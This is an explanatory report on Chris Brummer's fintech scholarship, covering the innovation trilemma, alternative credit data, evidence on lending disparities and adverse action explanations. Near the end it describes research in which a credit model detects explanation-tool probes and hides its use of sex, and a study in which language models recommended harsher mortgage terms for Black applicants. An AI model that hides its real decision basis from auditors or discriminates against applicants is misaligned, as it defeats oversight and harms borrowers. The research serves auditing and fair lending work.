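# Chris Brummer on algorithmic lending, robo-advice and consumer protection

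## Brummer's work on financial technology and the regulator's three-way trade-off

Chris Brummer is a law professor at Georgetown University who studies how governments should regulate new financial technology, or fintech. Fintech includes software that decides who gets a loan, rates borrowers or invests people's savings. Most of Brummer's writing on these products concerns the agencies that supervise them, particularly what an agency gives up when it chooses one kind of rule over another. Much of his recent scholarship listed by Georgetown Law is about cryptocurrency, so this report relies on a smaller group of works for his views on consumer lending.

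### Basic terms and the two main agencies

A credit score uses a person's borrowing record to estimate how likely they are to repay a loan. Lenders use it to decide whom to accept and what interest to charge. Traditional scores apply a fixed formula to facts such as missed payments and current debt. With machine learning, engineers instead give a program data on many past loans and their outcomes. The program derives a formula from patterns that went with repayment or default, and the lender applies it to new applicants. A robo-adviser uses algorithms to choose and manage a client's investments, often after the client answers a few questions about goals and tolerance for loss. Betterment, one such firm, managed $4.8 billion in June 2016.

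The two federal agencies that matter most here are the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The CFPB, which Congress created in 2010, oversees loans, credit cards, mortgages and other consumer financial products, including loans made by algorithm. If the lender is a bank, banking regulators oversee it too. The SEC oversees the markets for stocks and bonds and the firms that give investment advice, including large robo-advisers.

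### Writings and business interests

Brummer has taught at Georgetown since 2009, after teaching at Vanderbilt and spending a year as an academic fellow at the SEC. His first work to touch on algorithmic consumer finance was *FinTech* (Brummer and Gorfine, 2014), published that October by the Milken Institute, a think tank where he was then a senior fellow. It described an industry in which Wealthfront and Betterment offered automated advice to young savers, and Lending Club, Prosper and SoFi lent billions of dollars a year to individuals. Brummer and Gorfine credited new credit-risk models with shortening the wait for a loan and widening access to capital, but listed privacy, cybersecurity and transparency among the worries. They argued for rethinking regulation partly because such companies cost little to start. Agencies could once assume that a financial firm had enough capital to pay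 for a compliance department, but a fintech company may reach millions of customers from a loft with a handful of staff, who may not know which rules apply.

Brummer's *Disruptive Technology and Securities Regulation* (2015) is about automated trading and private markets, so it is more relevant to investors than to borrowers. His fullest statement on regulating financial technology followed in the Georgetown Law Journal's 2019 volume, in an article with Yesha Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt. He then wrote a short legal guide, *Brummer's Fintech Law in a Nutshell* (2019, copyright 2020), which covers marketplace lending and robo-advising. He also co-founded and hosts Fintech Beat, a podcast whose guests express their own views.

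Brummer has little on record about bias in lending. In Georgetown Law's *Professor Chris Brummer* (2018), an interview, he said he was particularly interested in using alternative data, which is information about a borrower that is not in a traditional credit file, such as phone or shopping records, for financial inclusion. He did not say there whether he thought it worked. He is also listed as a speaker at the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2025 Responsible AI Symposium* (2025), a civil rights group's conference on AI in government. His speaker page has a biography but no session title or remarks. One panel, *Fortifying Fair Housing* (2025), discussed algorithmic discrimination in housing and lending on April 29, but Brummer was not among its four speakers.

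Some of the companies Brummer has worked with have a stake in the rules he discusses:

- Fannie Mae (2021), which supplies money to the mortgage market, appointed him to its board in March 2021. The head of its federal regulator removed him and seven other directors in March 2025, as Hamilton reported in *FHFA Director William Pulte Overhauls Boards of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac*.
- PayPal named him to a six-member advisory council on cryptocurrency in February 2022, according to CoinDesk (2022). A speaker biography, CoinDesk's *Chris Brummer*, adds an undated seat on the board of PayPal Digital.
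- Public.com, an online broker, made him an independent director. FinanceFeeds' *Public.com names fintech and talent experts to board* reported the appointment together with the firm's growth in 2021.
- Bluprynt, a company he founded and runs, helps crypto firms meet disclosure rules. CoinDesk (2024) reported its launch in May 2024 with $1.7 million from backers including the broker Robinhood and PayPal's former chief executive, Dan Schulman. A later round raised $4.25 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Digital Asset OS Bluprynt Announces $4.25M Round*.

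Brookings, where he is a nonresident senior fellow, also lists past or present board service at K2 Integrity. The companies have different interests in regulation. Public.com and Robinhood are brokers regulated by the SEC. PayPal has lent to small businesses using its own transaction data, as Brummer and Gorfine noted in 2014. Bluprynt earns money when governments require disclosures in crypto, not in consumer credit. All the posts with a known start date began in 2021 or later, after the article with Yadav, so they are more relevant to what he has said since.

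### The innovation trilemma

Brummer and Yadav (2018) argue in *Fintech and the Innovation Trilemma* that a financial regulator can achieve at most two of three goals at a time: allowing innovation, protecting consumers and writing good rules. Their account adds the quality of the rules to the more common description of financial regulation as a contest between industry, which wants freedom to innovate, and regulators, who want to protect consumers.

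Market integrity is the broadest of the three. It includes fighting fraud, protecting consumers from unfair or illegal acts that could deprive them of money or rights, and keeping financial firms and markets sound. Brummer and Yadav think it requires comprehensive rules backed by mandatory disclosure and a credible threat of punishment.

Financial innovation is a goal because new products can serve the public. A cheap account on a phone may reach people whom banks ignored, and better data tools may help an agency spot fraud. Brummer and Yadav even suggest that regulators are arguably obliged to use their discretion to encourage useful technology.

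The remaining goal is clear rules, which Brummer and Yadav also call "rules simplicity". Firms should be able to understand a rule, anticipate how an agency will apply it, and comply without needing many lawyers. Brummer and Yadav insist that this is a goal in its own right, not just a means to the other two. Large companies can spread the cost of compliance over more customers than small ones can, so complicated rules protect incumbents.

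| Goals the regulator pursues | Kind of rule that results | What suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Market integrity and clear rules | Broad prohibitions | Innovation |
| Innovation and clear rules | Simple, light requirements | Market integrity, including consumer protection |
| Innovation and market integrity | Many rules and exemptions | Clarity, with higher costs for small firms |

The trade-off in the table arises because a new product may help some people and hurt others. An agency that wants to keep the benefits and prevent the harm has to tell them apart, and each distinction adds a condition or exception to the rules. It can keep the rules simple by banning the product and losing the benefits, or by allowing it without conditions and accepting the harm.

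Brummer and Yadav argue that today's fintech makes these choices harder, for reasons that apply directly to lending and advice. Firms use kinds of data that earlier lenders never had, their software increasingly learns for itself, and specialist start-ups take over single steps of a service that one bank used to provide whole. As a result, regulators know less about what they are regulating and have to write rules for more kinds of firm.

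### The historical cases

The evidence for the trilemma comes from American financial history. In the 1920s investors borrowed heavily to buy shares, and commercial banks loosened their lending standards and moved into the securities business. President Calvin Coolidge wanted business to be as independent of government as possible, and Washington mostly left finance alone. Brummer and Yadav interpret the decade as a choice of innovation and simplicity that led to instability and then to the crash of 1929.

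The New Deal reversed these priorities. Companies that sold securities to the public had to publish detailed information and keep it up to date, under strict rules against fraud. The Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 barred firms engaged mainly in banking from underwriting securities. Finance became safer, and financial innovation faced major obstacles for almost four decades.

Computers then changed the business. Banks pooled mortgages and other debts into bonds, and traders developed credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. In 1999 the Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act let commercial and investment banks combine again, and a year later Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation. In the report that prepared the derivatives law, a working group of senior officials listed innovation first among its aims and also promised legal certainty and lower systemic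 risk. On Brummer and Yadav's reading, policymakers in this period claimed all three goals at once but lost market integrity. When housing prices fell in 2007 and 2008, not even regulators knew which firms were exposed. Brummer and Yadav put the cost to the economy at around twenty trillion dollars.

Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd–Frank Act, which created the CFPB, moved many derivatives onto regulated exchanges and restricted banks' trading with their own money. The act ran to 848 pages and its implementing rules to nearly 22,000. In their proposal on the bank-trading restriction alone, four agencies asked the public 383 questions, divided into 1,420 smaller ones. Congress again put market integrity first, and this time the mood was openly hostile to innovation, with Senator Elizabeth Warren campaigning on the idea that banking should be boring.

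### An illustration from lending

The following example is not from Brummer and Yadav. Suppose lenders want to use phone bills and online shopping to score people with thin files, meaning credit records with too little history for a reliable score.

The regulator could ban alternative data outright. The rule would be short, any lender could follow it, and no borrower would be harmed by an untested score based on such data. But people with thin credit files would gain no better access to credit, even if they pay every bill on time.

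The agency could instead permit any model, provided the lender tells applicants that it uses one. This rule would also be simple. New lenders would enter quickly, and some would make good loans to people whom banks had turned away. Others would rely on a pattern that fails in the next recession, or charge people more because of where they shop, and the agency would learn of these problems from complaints.

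The regulator could instead write a detailed rule. For example, lenders could use phone and utility payments but not social media. They would have to test each model on past loans not used to train it, compare approval rates by race and sex, and repeat the tests after any major change. Lenders below a certain size would be exempt. Useful models would have a good chance of passing these tests, unlike many harmful ones. But a start-up slightly above the exemption limit would need a lawyer and a statistician before making its first loan.

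### How well the argument holds

The trilemma is persuasive as a description of a choice that agencies face, but much less secure as a law of regulation. Brummer and Yadav introduce it as a hypothesis, yet they also write that the trade-offs follow "necessarily" and "invariably". A few episodes from one country cannot establish that. They chose these eras partly because the policies came close to the extremes of the model, and extreme cases are weak evidence about the middle, where an agency might accept a slightly longer rule in return for much more safety. All three goals come in degrees, and the theory has no way to measure them.

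The New Deal and Dodd–Frank also fit the trade-off awkwardly. Brummer and Yadav describe both as complex and unfriendly to innovation, so each achieved only one of the three goals. This is consistent with "at most two", but it leaves unexplained why such complex rules allowed so little room for new products. Their account of Dodd–Frank offers a partial answer. Several agencies worked on the same problems and made overlapping, sometimes contradictory demands, and public consultation added formulas and exceptions. Better coordination might have removed some of that complexity without harming the other goals. The history also has no clear case of detailed rules keeping markets both safe and innovative, which is the remaining pair of goals and the one most relevant to algorithmic lending today.

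Brummer and Yadav consider one rival explanation, that regulation simply follows politics, with rules loosening in a boom and voters demanding punishment after a crash. They reply that each shift was also a reaction to the trade-offs of the previous policy. This is plausible, but the same sequence of booms and crashes fits both accounts, and nothing in the cases favors one over the other.

A more basic difficulty is that Brummer and Yadav use "clear" and "simple" for the same goal, though a rule can be one without the other. The detailed lending rule above is long, but each of its requirements could be perfectly clear. A one-line rule requiring lenders to be fair would be simple, but no lender could predict what it meant. The SEC's test for whether an unusual product is a security has four short conditions, yet Brummer and Yadav observe that its application to digital tokens left firms uncertain.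 Brummer and Gorfine had already noted in 2014 that broad principles make compliance depend on the facts of each case.

The argument depends on whether one of the three goals is clarity or simplicity. If it is clarity, a long and precise rule might achieve all three goals, though at a cost. If it is simplicity, the trilemma holds almost by definition, since a simple rule cannot draw many distinctions. The strongest version of the argument is about cost. Telling good products from bad ones takes detailed rules, and small firms find it hardest to afford compliance with them. An agency can reduce that cost, for instance with free testing tools or plain guidance, so the trilemma is less of a fixed limit than its name suggests.

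Neither fairness nor preventing discrimination is a separate goal in the scheme. Unlawful discrimination in lending would fall under market integrity, alongside fraud and bank failures, because that goal includes protecting consumers from illegal acts that deprive them of rights. Fairness appears within market integrity, as the protection of consumers from unfair acts, and within clear rules, as the idea that everyone in a market should be able to understand its rules. This gap matters for the study of lending algorithms because a credit market can be stable and free of fraud while its models reject qualified applicants from one group more often than those from another. A regulator who looked only at overall market integrity might miss this. Brummer and Yadav concede in a footnote that aims within market integrity can conflict, because consumer protection costs banks money and lower profits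 can make them less safe. The same reasoning would support treating equal access to credit as a fourth goal, with its own trade-offs.

Direct published criticism of the trilemma is hard to find, and so is any reply from Brummer or Yadav. Other scholars have mostly adopted the trilemma. Universität Hamburg's Institute of Law and Economics summarized it approvingly in February 2021, shortly before Yadav spoke at a workshop there. *Fintech and International Financial Regulation*, a 2020 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, cites it together with a later article by Yadav alone.

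A broader critique of fintech policy challenges the premises of the three-way trade-off. In *Technology v. Technocracy*, Omarova argues that fintech is changing the whole financial system, while regulators respond at the level of single firms and transactions. They use tools such as regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under special conditions. On this view, even a well-chosen rule for each product could leave the larger problem unsolved.

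*Fintech and Techno-Solutionism* challenges the value of innovation itself, arguing that some fintech products fail to solve the problems they claim to address, do harm, and deserve no accommodating rules. Applied to the trilemma, this means that an agency that bans a product with no real benefit gets a clear rule and a safer market without giving up anything of value. The ban on alternative data in the illustration gives up a real benefit only if such data helps people with thin files get loans they can repay.

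## How lending algorithms can widen or narrow access to credit

Brummer and Yadav predict that a wider range of data could help or hurt people with thin credit files. Lenders could use the data to recognize good borrowers whom traditional scores miss, but they could also end up charging more to the groups that banks excluded in the past. Most of the evidence on these predictions is newer than the article.

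### From application to price

Traditional lenders look at an applicant's income, debts and credit score. Brummer and Yadav describe online lenders that also consider social media activity, hobbies, shopping, SAT scores and punctuation in text messages. Some require applicants to install an app that collects data stored on their phones, such as contacts. The firm that makes the app may not be the lender, and the lender may later sell the loan to a bank.

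A model trained on past loans turns these facts into an estimated chance of default. Brummer and Yadav stress that a machine-learning model can keep adjusting as new data arrive. The weight it gives to a punctuation habit may therefore change without anyone deciding to change it.

A recent audit is more informative than the article about how risk is turned into a price. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied a large US online platform that automates both approval and pricing. The platform estimates the share of each loan that it expects never to collect. For each period, it multiplies the probability of default by the balance then owed, minus any expected recovery, then adds up the results and divides by the original loan. It then prices the loan to reach a target return, which is higher for riskier loans.

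An example, not taken from either work, shows how sensitive the interest rate is to the estimated chance of default. A lender wants to earn 5% on a one-year loan of $1,000 and expects to recover $200 if the borrower defaults. If the chance of default is 10%, the lender must charge 14.4% interest. If its model wrongly estimates the chance at 15%, the lender charges 20%, and its average return on such borrowers is 10% instead of 5%.

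### The case for wider data

Brummer and Yadav argue that relying only on established credit histories may exclude communities that have historically lacked access to credit. A borrower's shopping habits or social contacts might give the lender another reason to approve a loan, which could help many people. Bruckner's *The Promise and Perils of Algorithmic Lenders' Use of Big Data* (2018) cites a 2015 CFPB count of 26 million Americans with no credit history and another 19 million whose records were too thin or too old to score. According to FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests new lending data and techniques, the most widely used models cannot score almost 30% of Black and Hispanic consumers, compared with 16% of White and Asian consumers.

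Alternative data can widen access to credit only if it predicts repayment, and does so for people without an ordinary credit record. There is good evidence on the first point. Berg and colleagues found in a 2019 study that the digital traces customers leave with an online business predicted default at least as well as credit bureau scores (summarized in Philippon 2019, *On Fintech and Financial Inclusion*).

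The second point has less direct support. In *Modernizing Access to Credit for Younger Entrepreneurs*, Hair, Howell and colleagues (2025) found that lenders who relied more on bank-account cash flow approved more younger business owners relative to older ones. Younger owners have had less time to build a credit record, so the finding is close to the thin-file argument, but it concerns business loans.

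Brummer and Yadav rely on a 2017 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia by Julapa Jagtiani and Catharine Lemieux. They cite it both for the potential of alternative data to improve inclusion and for the warning that minority communities could fare worse.

### How missing and false data can harm borrowers

A lender finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. If banks turned away most of a community for decades, their records contain few examples of its members repaying. Brummer and Yadav warn that some algorithms may treat such gaps as grounds for higher interest rates and tighter terms. In the pricing illustration, the rate would rise from 14.4% to 20% with no change in the borrower. The higher payments could then cause some defaults, which would make the model's estimate look right.

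They next discuss false or noisy data. Information from websites and social media may be wrong, outdated or deliberately faked, and automated systems can act on it before anyone checks. Their examples come mostly from securities trading, including a fake 2013 tweet about an explosion at the White House that moved the stock market. Lending is slower, so this part of the argument applies less well to it. A closer parallel would be several lenders buying the same faulty record and all refusing the same person.

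Brummer and Yadav also point out that no one can yet know how a technology only a few years old performs in different market conditions. This matters most for lenders in a recession, when patterns learned in good years may no longer hold.

Collecting more kinds of data also reduces privacy, and Brummer and Yadav think historically disadvantaged communities may be especially vulnerable to this. One likely reason is that people with thin credit files, whom the wider data is meant to help, may be unable to qualify without sharing a phone's contents. An applicant with a long credit record can refuse and borrow elsewhere. A lending app may also collect the names and numbers of friends who never applied for a loan.

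### Approval rates in two equally reliable groups

The following example is also not from Brummer and Yadav. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In both groups 80% would repay, and that rate is the same for applicants with and without thin files. The groups differ only in how many applicants have thin files, 160 in A and 300 in B, which is roughly the difference that FinRegLab reports. The lender approves 75% of the applicants it can score and refuses everyone else.

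It approves 630 people in A and 525 in B, so B's approval rate is 83% of A's. The people it refuses for lack of a record include 128 in A and 240 in B who would have repaid.

Suppose the lender adds alternative data. If the data are equally useful for both groups, the lender might approve 60% of thin-file applicants in each. If the data come from services that few people in group B use, it might approve 60% in group A but only 20% in group B.

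| Data the lender uses | Approved in A | Approved in B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit records only | 63.0% | 52.5% | 0.83 |
| Alternative data that work equally well for both groups | 72.6% | 70.5% | 0.97 |
| Alternative data that work mainly for A | 72.6% | 58.5% | 0.81 |

In the last row, both groups get more loans than before, but B falls further behind. A lender could report that its new model had approved more people in B, and a critic could report that it had widened the gap, and both would be right.

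The ratio is informative here because the groups are constructed to repay equally well. Coots and colleagues caution that with real applicants, a low ratio may reflect only differences in creditworthiness.

### How a proxy carries a trait into the model

Lenders usually leave race and sex out of their models, but other facts can stand in for them. Bruckner gives an example from outside lending. In 2016 Bloomberg reported that Amazon's same-day delivery excluded predominantly Black ZIP codes in several cities, including the Roxbury neighborhood of Boston, which was surrounded by areas that had the service. Amazon said it had chosen areas with many existing Prime members, and it later extended the service to every ZIP code in those cities.

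A model can produce the same effect even if nobody chooses the proxy. Suppose two other groups, C and D, are the same size. In past loans, 10% of C and 15% of D defaulted, perhaps because D had lower savings or worse loan terms. In C, 20% of people shop at a particular discount store, compared with 60% in D. Within each group, people who shop there default at the same rate as people who don't.

A model without data on group membership will still rate the store's customers as riskier. Three quarters of these customers belong to D, so about 13.8% of the store's customers defaulted, compared with 11.7% of everyone else. A reliable member of C who shops there is therefore rated as riskier, and D as a whole pays more because more of its members shop there. Dropping the store from the data may not help if neighborhood or phone model carries similar information.

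However, the proxy captures only part of the difference in default rates. The model predicts an average rate of 12.9% for D, where the actual rate is 15%, and 12.1% for C, where the actual rate is 10%. A model that excludes group membership can therefore penalize individuals in D for a habit that has no effect on repayment and still underestimate D's overall risk.

### Evidence from mortgage lending

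Brummer and Yadav cite an October 2018 draft of a mortgage pricing study by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues. The draft found that both face-to-face and fintech lenders charged Latino and Black borrowers interest rates 6 to 9 basis points (0.06 to 0.09 percentage points) higher than other borrowers. Philippon, also citing a 2018 version of the study, reported that fintech algorithms discriminated 40% less than face-to-face lenders.

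The published results are more mixed. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, examined mortgages that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insured or that government-sponsored companies such as Fannie Mae turned into securities. Guarantees leave lenders with little credit risk on these loans, so they have little reason to charge equally risky borrowers different rates. Latino and Black borrowers nevertheless paid significantly more, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. The gap at fintech lenders was similar for loans securitized by government-sponsored companies, but smaller for FHA loans made in 2009–2015 and for FHA refinancing in 2018–2019.

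These results support the worry that automation leaves minority borrowers paying more, but not the mechanism Brummer and Yadav propose. A lender that carries little credit risk has little reason to charge extra for a limited credit history. It may instead charge more where borrowers are less likely to compare offers. Borrowers' choices may also explain some of the gap, since they can pay an upfront fee for a lower rate.

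*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential application data to study mortgage approvals. Automated systems that did not consider race approved minority applicants less often, and those applicants tended to have lower credit scores and more debt relative to what they owned. Observable risk explained most of the racial gap in denials, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least some of the remaining 1 to 2 percentage points. This is evidence against widespread unequal treatment of similar applicants in recent years. It does not settle whether credit scores themselves understate how reliably people with a history of exclusion would repay, the problem Brummer and Yadav raise.

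Other mortgage research supports both predictions. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, an article accepted by AEA Papers and Proceedings, found that automated underwriting was associated with smaller racial gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. Fuster and colleagues (2022) simulated a mortgage market in which lenders adopt machine learning. According to a summary in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), prediction improved and credit expanded overall, but the difference in interest rates between racial groups could widen. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) suggests that one reason is that machine-learning models use more variables, some of which may act as proxies for race.

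### Evidence on machine learning and bank-account data

Zhao and Cochran (2025) provide the most direct test of new methods against old ones in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a FinRegLab study funded by JPMorgan Chase and Capital One. They compared logistic regression, the standard statistical method for credit scoring, with a common machine-learning method. They combined credit bureau records with bank-account data and checked each model's predictions against what happened to accounts opened in 2018 and 2019.

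A cutoff suited to mainstream lenders accepted applicants with an estimated default risk of up to 3%. At that cutoff, the standard model with credit bureau data approved 65.2% of applicants. Machine learning raised this by 2.5 percentage points, and machine learning with bank-account data raised it by 3 points. Both also approved fewer people who went on to default. At cutoffs more typical of subprime lenders, machine learning raised approvals by less and sometimes reduced them.

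Zhao and Cochran also measured how well each model ranked borrowers within racial groups. Their accuracy score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model and data | Black and Hispanic consumers | White consumers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, credit bureau data | 0.8459 | 0.8704 | 0.0245 |
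| Machine learning, credit bureau data | 0.8709 | 0.8851 | 0.0142 |
| Machine learning, credit bureau and bank-account data | 0.8744 | 0.8863 | 0.0119 |

The standard model was less accurate for Black and Hispanic consumers, and the best new model cut this accuracy gap by about half. Most of the improvement came from the method, not the extra data. This supports the argument that algorithms can widen access to credit, but only for people who already had credit records. The central claim about people with thin files remains largely untested because the data included only about 2,000 people without a traditional score and 3,000 who had a score but no more than two credit accounts, too few for reliable results. The sample was also skewed toward people with good credit and higher incomes.

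Lenders report bigger gains. In its *2025 Access to Credit Report*, Upstart calculates that in 2025 its personal-loan model could approve 41% more applicants overall than a more traditional model, and 52% more Black applicants, at interest rates about a third lower. If both models assessed the same people, the approval rate of Black applicants relative to all applicants would be about 8% higher under Upstart's model. But Upstart is assessing its own product, and the results depend heavily on which traditional model it chose for comparison.

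### Evidence from an audit of one online lender

Coots and colleagues tested loan prices instead of approvals. They examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that the platform made in 2019, with access to all the variables in its risk model. Their test builds on the earlier pricing example, in which a lender that overestimated a borrower's risk earned 10% instead of 5%. If a lender prices risk accurately, it should earn similar returns on every group. Unusually high returns from one group suggest that its members paid too much for their level of risk.

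The platform earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. Black borrowers therefore paid less than others relative to their actual risk, and women paid more than men. The platform's target returns for Black borrowers were among the highest, so it was not deliberately accepting lower returns from them. Differences in how people shopped for loans did not appear to explain the gaps either.

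The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same variables. Without race or sex, the substitute underestimated defaults among Black borrowers and overestimated them among women. As in the store illustration, the first error can arise because the permitted variables may capture only part of a difference between groups. Adding estimates of race and sex corrected both errors but raised overall accuracy only from 0.665 to 0.667, on the scale Zhao and Cochran used. A lender that checked only overall accuracy would probably have missed the problem.

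For Black borrowers, this is the opposite of what Brummer and Yadav feared. The results for women are closer to their warning, although the audit does not trace the overcharge to gaps in women's credit records. The audit covers one lender, uses race inferred from names and addresses, and cannot detect unfair refusals, because people who were refused have no repayments to compare. A lender could price its loans fairly and still turn away good applicants who have little credit history.

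In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2025) gave language models real loan applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for White ones, especially when credit scores were low. Missing records cannot explain these gaps, because the applications were otherwise identical. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap and reduced the gap in rates. The experiment tested models available by 2025, not lenders' decisions.

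### Brummer's question to Zest AI

In *Tackling bias with math and Zest* (2021), an episode of his podcast, Brummer spoke with the top executives of Zest AI. According to Roll Call's show notes, they discussed whether better math can help tackle racial bias in lending. The notes don't include an answer from Brummer, so the episode is evidence only of his interest in the question.

His guests had a commercial interest in a positive answer, because Zest sells machine-learning software for credit decisions. The company made its case more fully on a different podcast, Regulation Innovation's *Transforming Credit Access with Machine Learning*. Its executives Mike de Vere and Teddy Flo argued that some rules lock in old math that is inaccurate and excludes people by race. They wanted regulators to reward lenders that find less discriminatory models. They also discussed the risk of AI trained on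 biased data making bias worse.

Zhao and Cochran's results support part of Zest's case, since better methods reduced the difference in accuracy between groups. But a more accurate model does not always approve more people from a disadvantaged group. Coots and colleagues estimated that their corrected model would raise approvals of women by 1.5 percentage points, but lower approvals of Black applicants by 3 points and raise Black applicants' average interest rate by 0.8 points. Fair lending law bars lenders from using race or sex as this model does. Even if the law allowed it, people could disagree about whether the model is an improvement. Someone who defines bias as charging people more than their risk justifies would say it is, while someone concerned with unequal access to credit could call it a step backward.

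## What explanations and disclosures can do for borrowers and investors

Brummer and Yadav describe machine-learning systems as black boxes for regulators, meaning models whose route from input to output people cannot readily follow. They argue that such a system may produce results that nobody can predict in advance or easily correct while it runs. An agency that wants to control the risks must first work out how the system is likely to behave, which takes expertise and money. If this work costs too much, the agency's rules will fit the technology badly. Brummer and Yadav also warn that an agency short of resources may rely on the firms it supervises to interpret their data, and may end up serving those firms' interests.

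This argument is about what regulators can know. A full theory of explainability, meaning how accurately a firm can tell people why a model produced a given result, would also have to cover what a rejected borrower should learn and how anyone could check that an explanation was true.

### Whether credit models reprogram themselves

Part of the argument depends on Brummer and Yadav's claim that models keep adjusting themselves, with varying degrees of human supervision. For consumer lending this is mostly wrong, because the usual credit model is fixed between updates. In *FinRegLab Testimony*, a 2023 statement to the Senate Banking Committee, FinRegLab's chief executive, Koide, described credit models as simpler than many other machine-learning models in finance. Lenders train them on carefully selected data and test them extensively, both initially and at each update. Even fraud-detection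 models, which firms update more often, do not necessarily adjust themselves without developers starting and checking the change.

The claim fits robo-advisers even less well. Paterson, Miller and Lyons (2023), in *Demystifying Consumer-Facing Fintech*, found that these services typically use rules written by people to match each client's questionnaire answers to one of the firm's existing portfolios.

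A fixed model is easier to supervise than a self-adjusting one because an examiner can run test applications through it before its release, and a lender can rerun a disputed application and get the same result. But if a fixed formula combines hundreds of facts, people may still be unable to understand how it produces its results.

### How a lender finds its reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the CFPB's Regulation B, which implements it, entitle rejected applicants to a statement of reasons, known as an adverse action notice. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) summarized the requirement that the reasons be specific, be the principal ones, and accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. Notices are supposed to help expose discrimination and help applicants correct mistakes or improve their credit. The official commentary on Regulation B does not require a lender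 to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice can cite "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

With a simple score, a lender can find the reasons for a denial by subtraction. For example, an applicant might need 65 points and get 52. The lender compares the applicant with people who only just passed.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
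|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances relative to limits | 10 | 19 | 9 |
| Length of credit history | 11 | 14 | 3 |
| Payment record | 31 | 33 | 2 |
| Total | 52 | 66 | 14 |

High card balances are the main reason, followed by a short credit history. The commentary accepts both this method and a comparison with the average of all applicants.

Subtraction doesn't work for a complex model, because the effect of one fact can depend on the others. Many lenders and software firms therefore use attribution methods, which divide a prediction among the facts behind it. A common one relies on Shapley values, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who devised them to divide joint earnings among the members of a group. The software starts from a reference case and adds the applicant's facts one at a time, recording how much each changes the predicted risk. It repeats this for every order and averages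 the results. With 20 facts there are more than two quintillion orders, so in practice the software has to take shortcuts.

Two facts are enough to show the method. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a lender rejects anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 10%, and that its model gives these estimates:

| | Long credit history | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Low card balances | 4% | 6% |
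| High card balances | 8% | 20% |

An applicant with high balances and a short history has a 20% risk, 16 points above a reference customer with neither problem. If the software adds the balances first, they account for 4 points and the short history for 12. If it adds the history first, the history accounts for 2 points and the balances for 14. Averaged over the two orders, the balances account for 9 points and the history for 7, so the notice would list high balances first.

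Now suppose the lender's reference customer has high balances and a long history, with a risk of 8%. The applicant's balances are the same, so the short history accounts for all 12 points of the difference in risk. The model and the applicant have not changed, but the lender now gives a different reason in the notice. This reason is also less useful, because paying down the balances would cut the applicant's risk to 6% and win approval, while a longer credit history takes years to build.

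Both calculations are correct, so a rule that required only accurate arithmetic would allow either notice. The choice of reference customer therefore needs as much scrutiny as the software. Simple scores involve a similar choice, but the lender can easily see the effect of each comparison.

### Tests of explanation software

FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested tools from seven companies, including Zest AI, as well as open-source methods. According to Koide, some gave reliable information about important aspects of a model's behavior, but none was best at every regulatory task. Results depended on choosing a tool that suited the model and the task, and on understanding the underlying data when interpreting the output. An agency therefore could not approve one tool and assume that every lender using it was giving accurate reasons.

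*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) examined how a dishonest firm could manipulate two widely used programs for explaining a model's decisions. Both programs feed the model altered versions of a record and track how its output changes. Using a standard set of 1,000 German credit records, the researchers built a model that judged real applicants by sex alone but switched to a harmless rule when it detected one of these altered records. The explanations could then point to the harmless factor instead of sex. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME, but it could still be fooled. This bears on Brummer and Yadav's concern about relying on supervised firms, because an examiner who receives only the explanations, without the model, may be unable to detect the deception.

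### Accurate notices and unequal results

Even accurate reasons for a rejection may not reveal a disparity between groups. Suppose a lender rejects people whose card balances exceed 60% of their credit limits. Applicants in groups E and F have similar debts, but earlier lenders gave members of F lower limits. Someone in E who owes $1,800 on a $4,000 limit has used 45% of it and is approved. Someone in F with the same debt and a $2,500 limit has used 72% and is rejected.

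The lender turns down 100 people in E and 250 in F. All 350 get the same accurate reason, that their balances are too high relative to their limits. No applicant can tell from the notice that the lender rejects people in F two and a half times as often as people in E. To find that out, someone has to count the decisions by group, which is difficult because lenders generally may not ask about race except on mortgage applications.

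The count alone would not show that the lender broke the law. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, so it would matter whether the lender could predict repayment equally well from the amount owed. The law is also changing. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) describes a new CFPB rule on disparate-impact liability under Regulation B. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports an October lawsuit over the agency's narrowing of the regulation.

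Notices are better at exposing a false reason, or one that the lender applies to some people and not others. For disparities between groups, other methods seem to work better. In FinRegLab's research, the traditional approach was to find the facts that contributed most to a disparity and then drop or adjust them. Koide reported that software that generated many alternative models found some that were more accurate and had smaller disparities than the models this approach produced. The software method did not require explaining the original model first.

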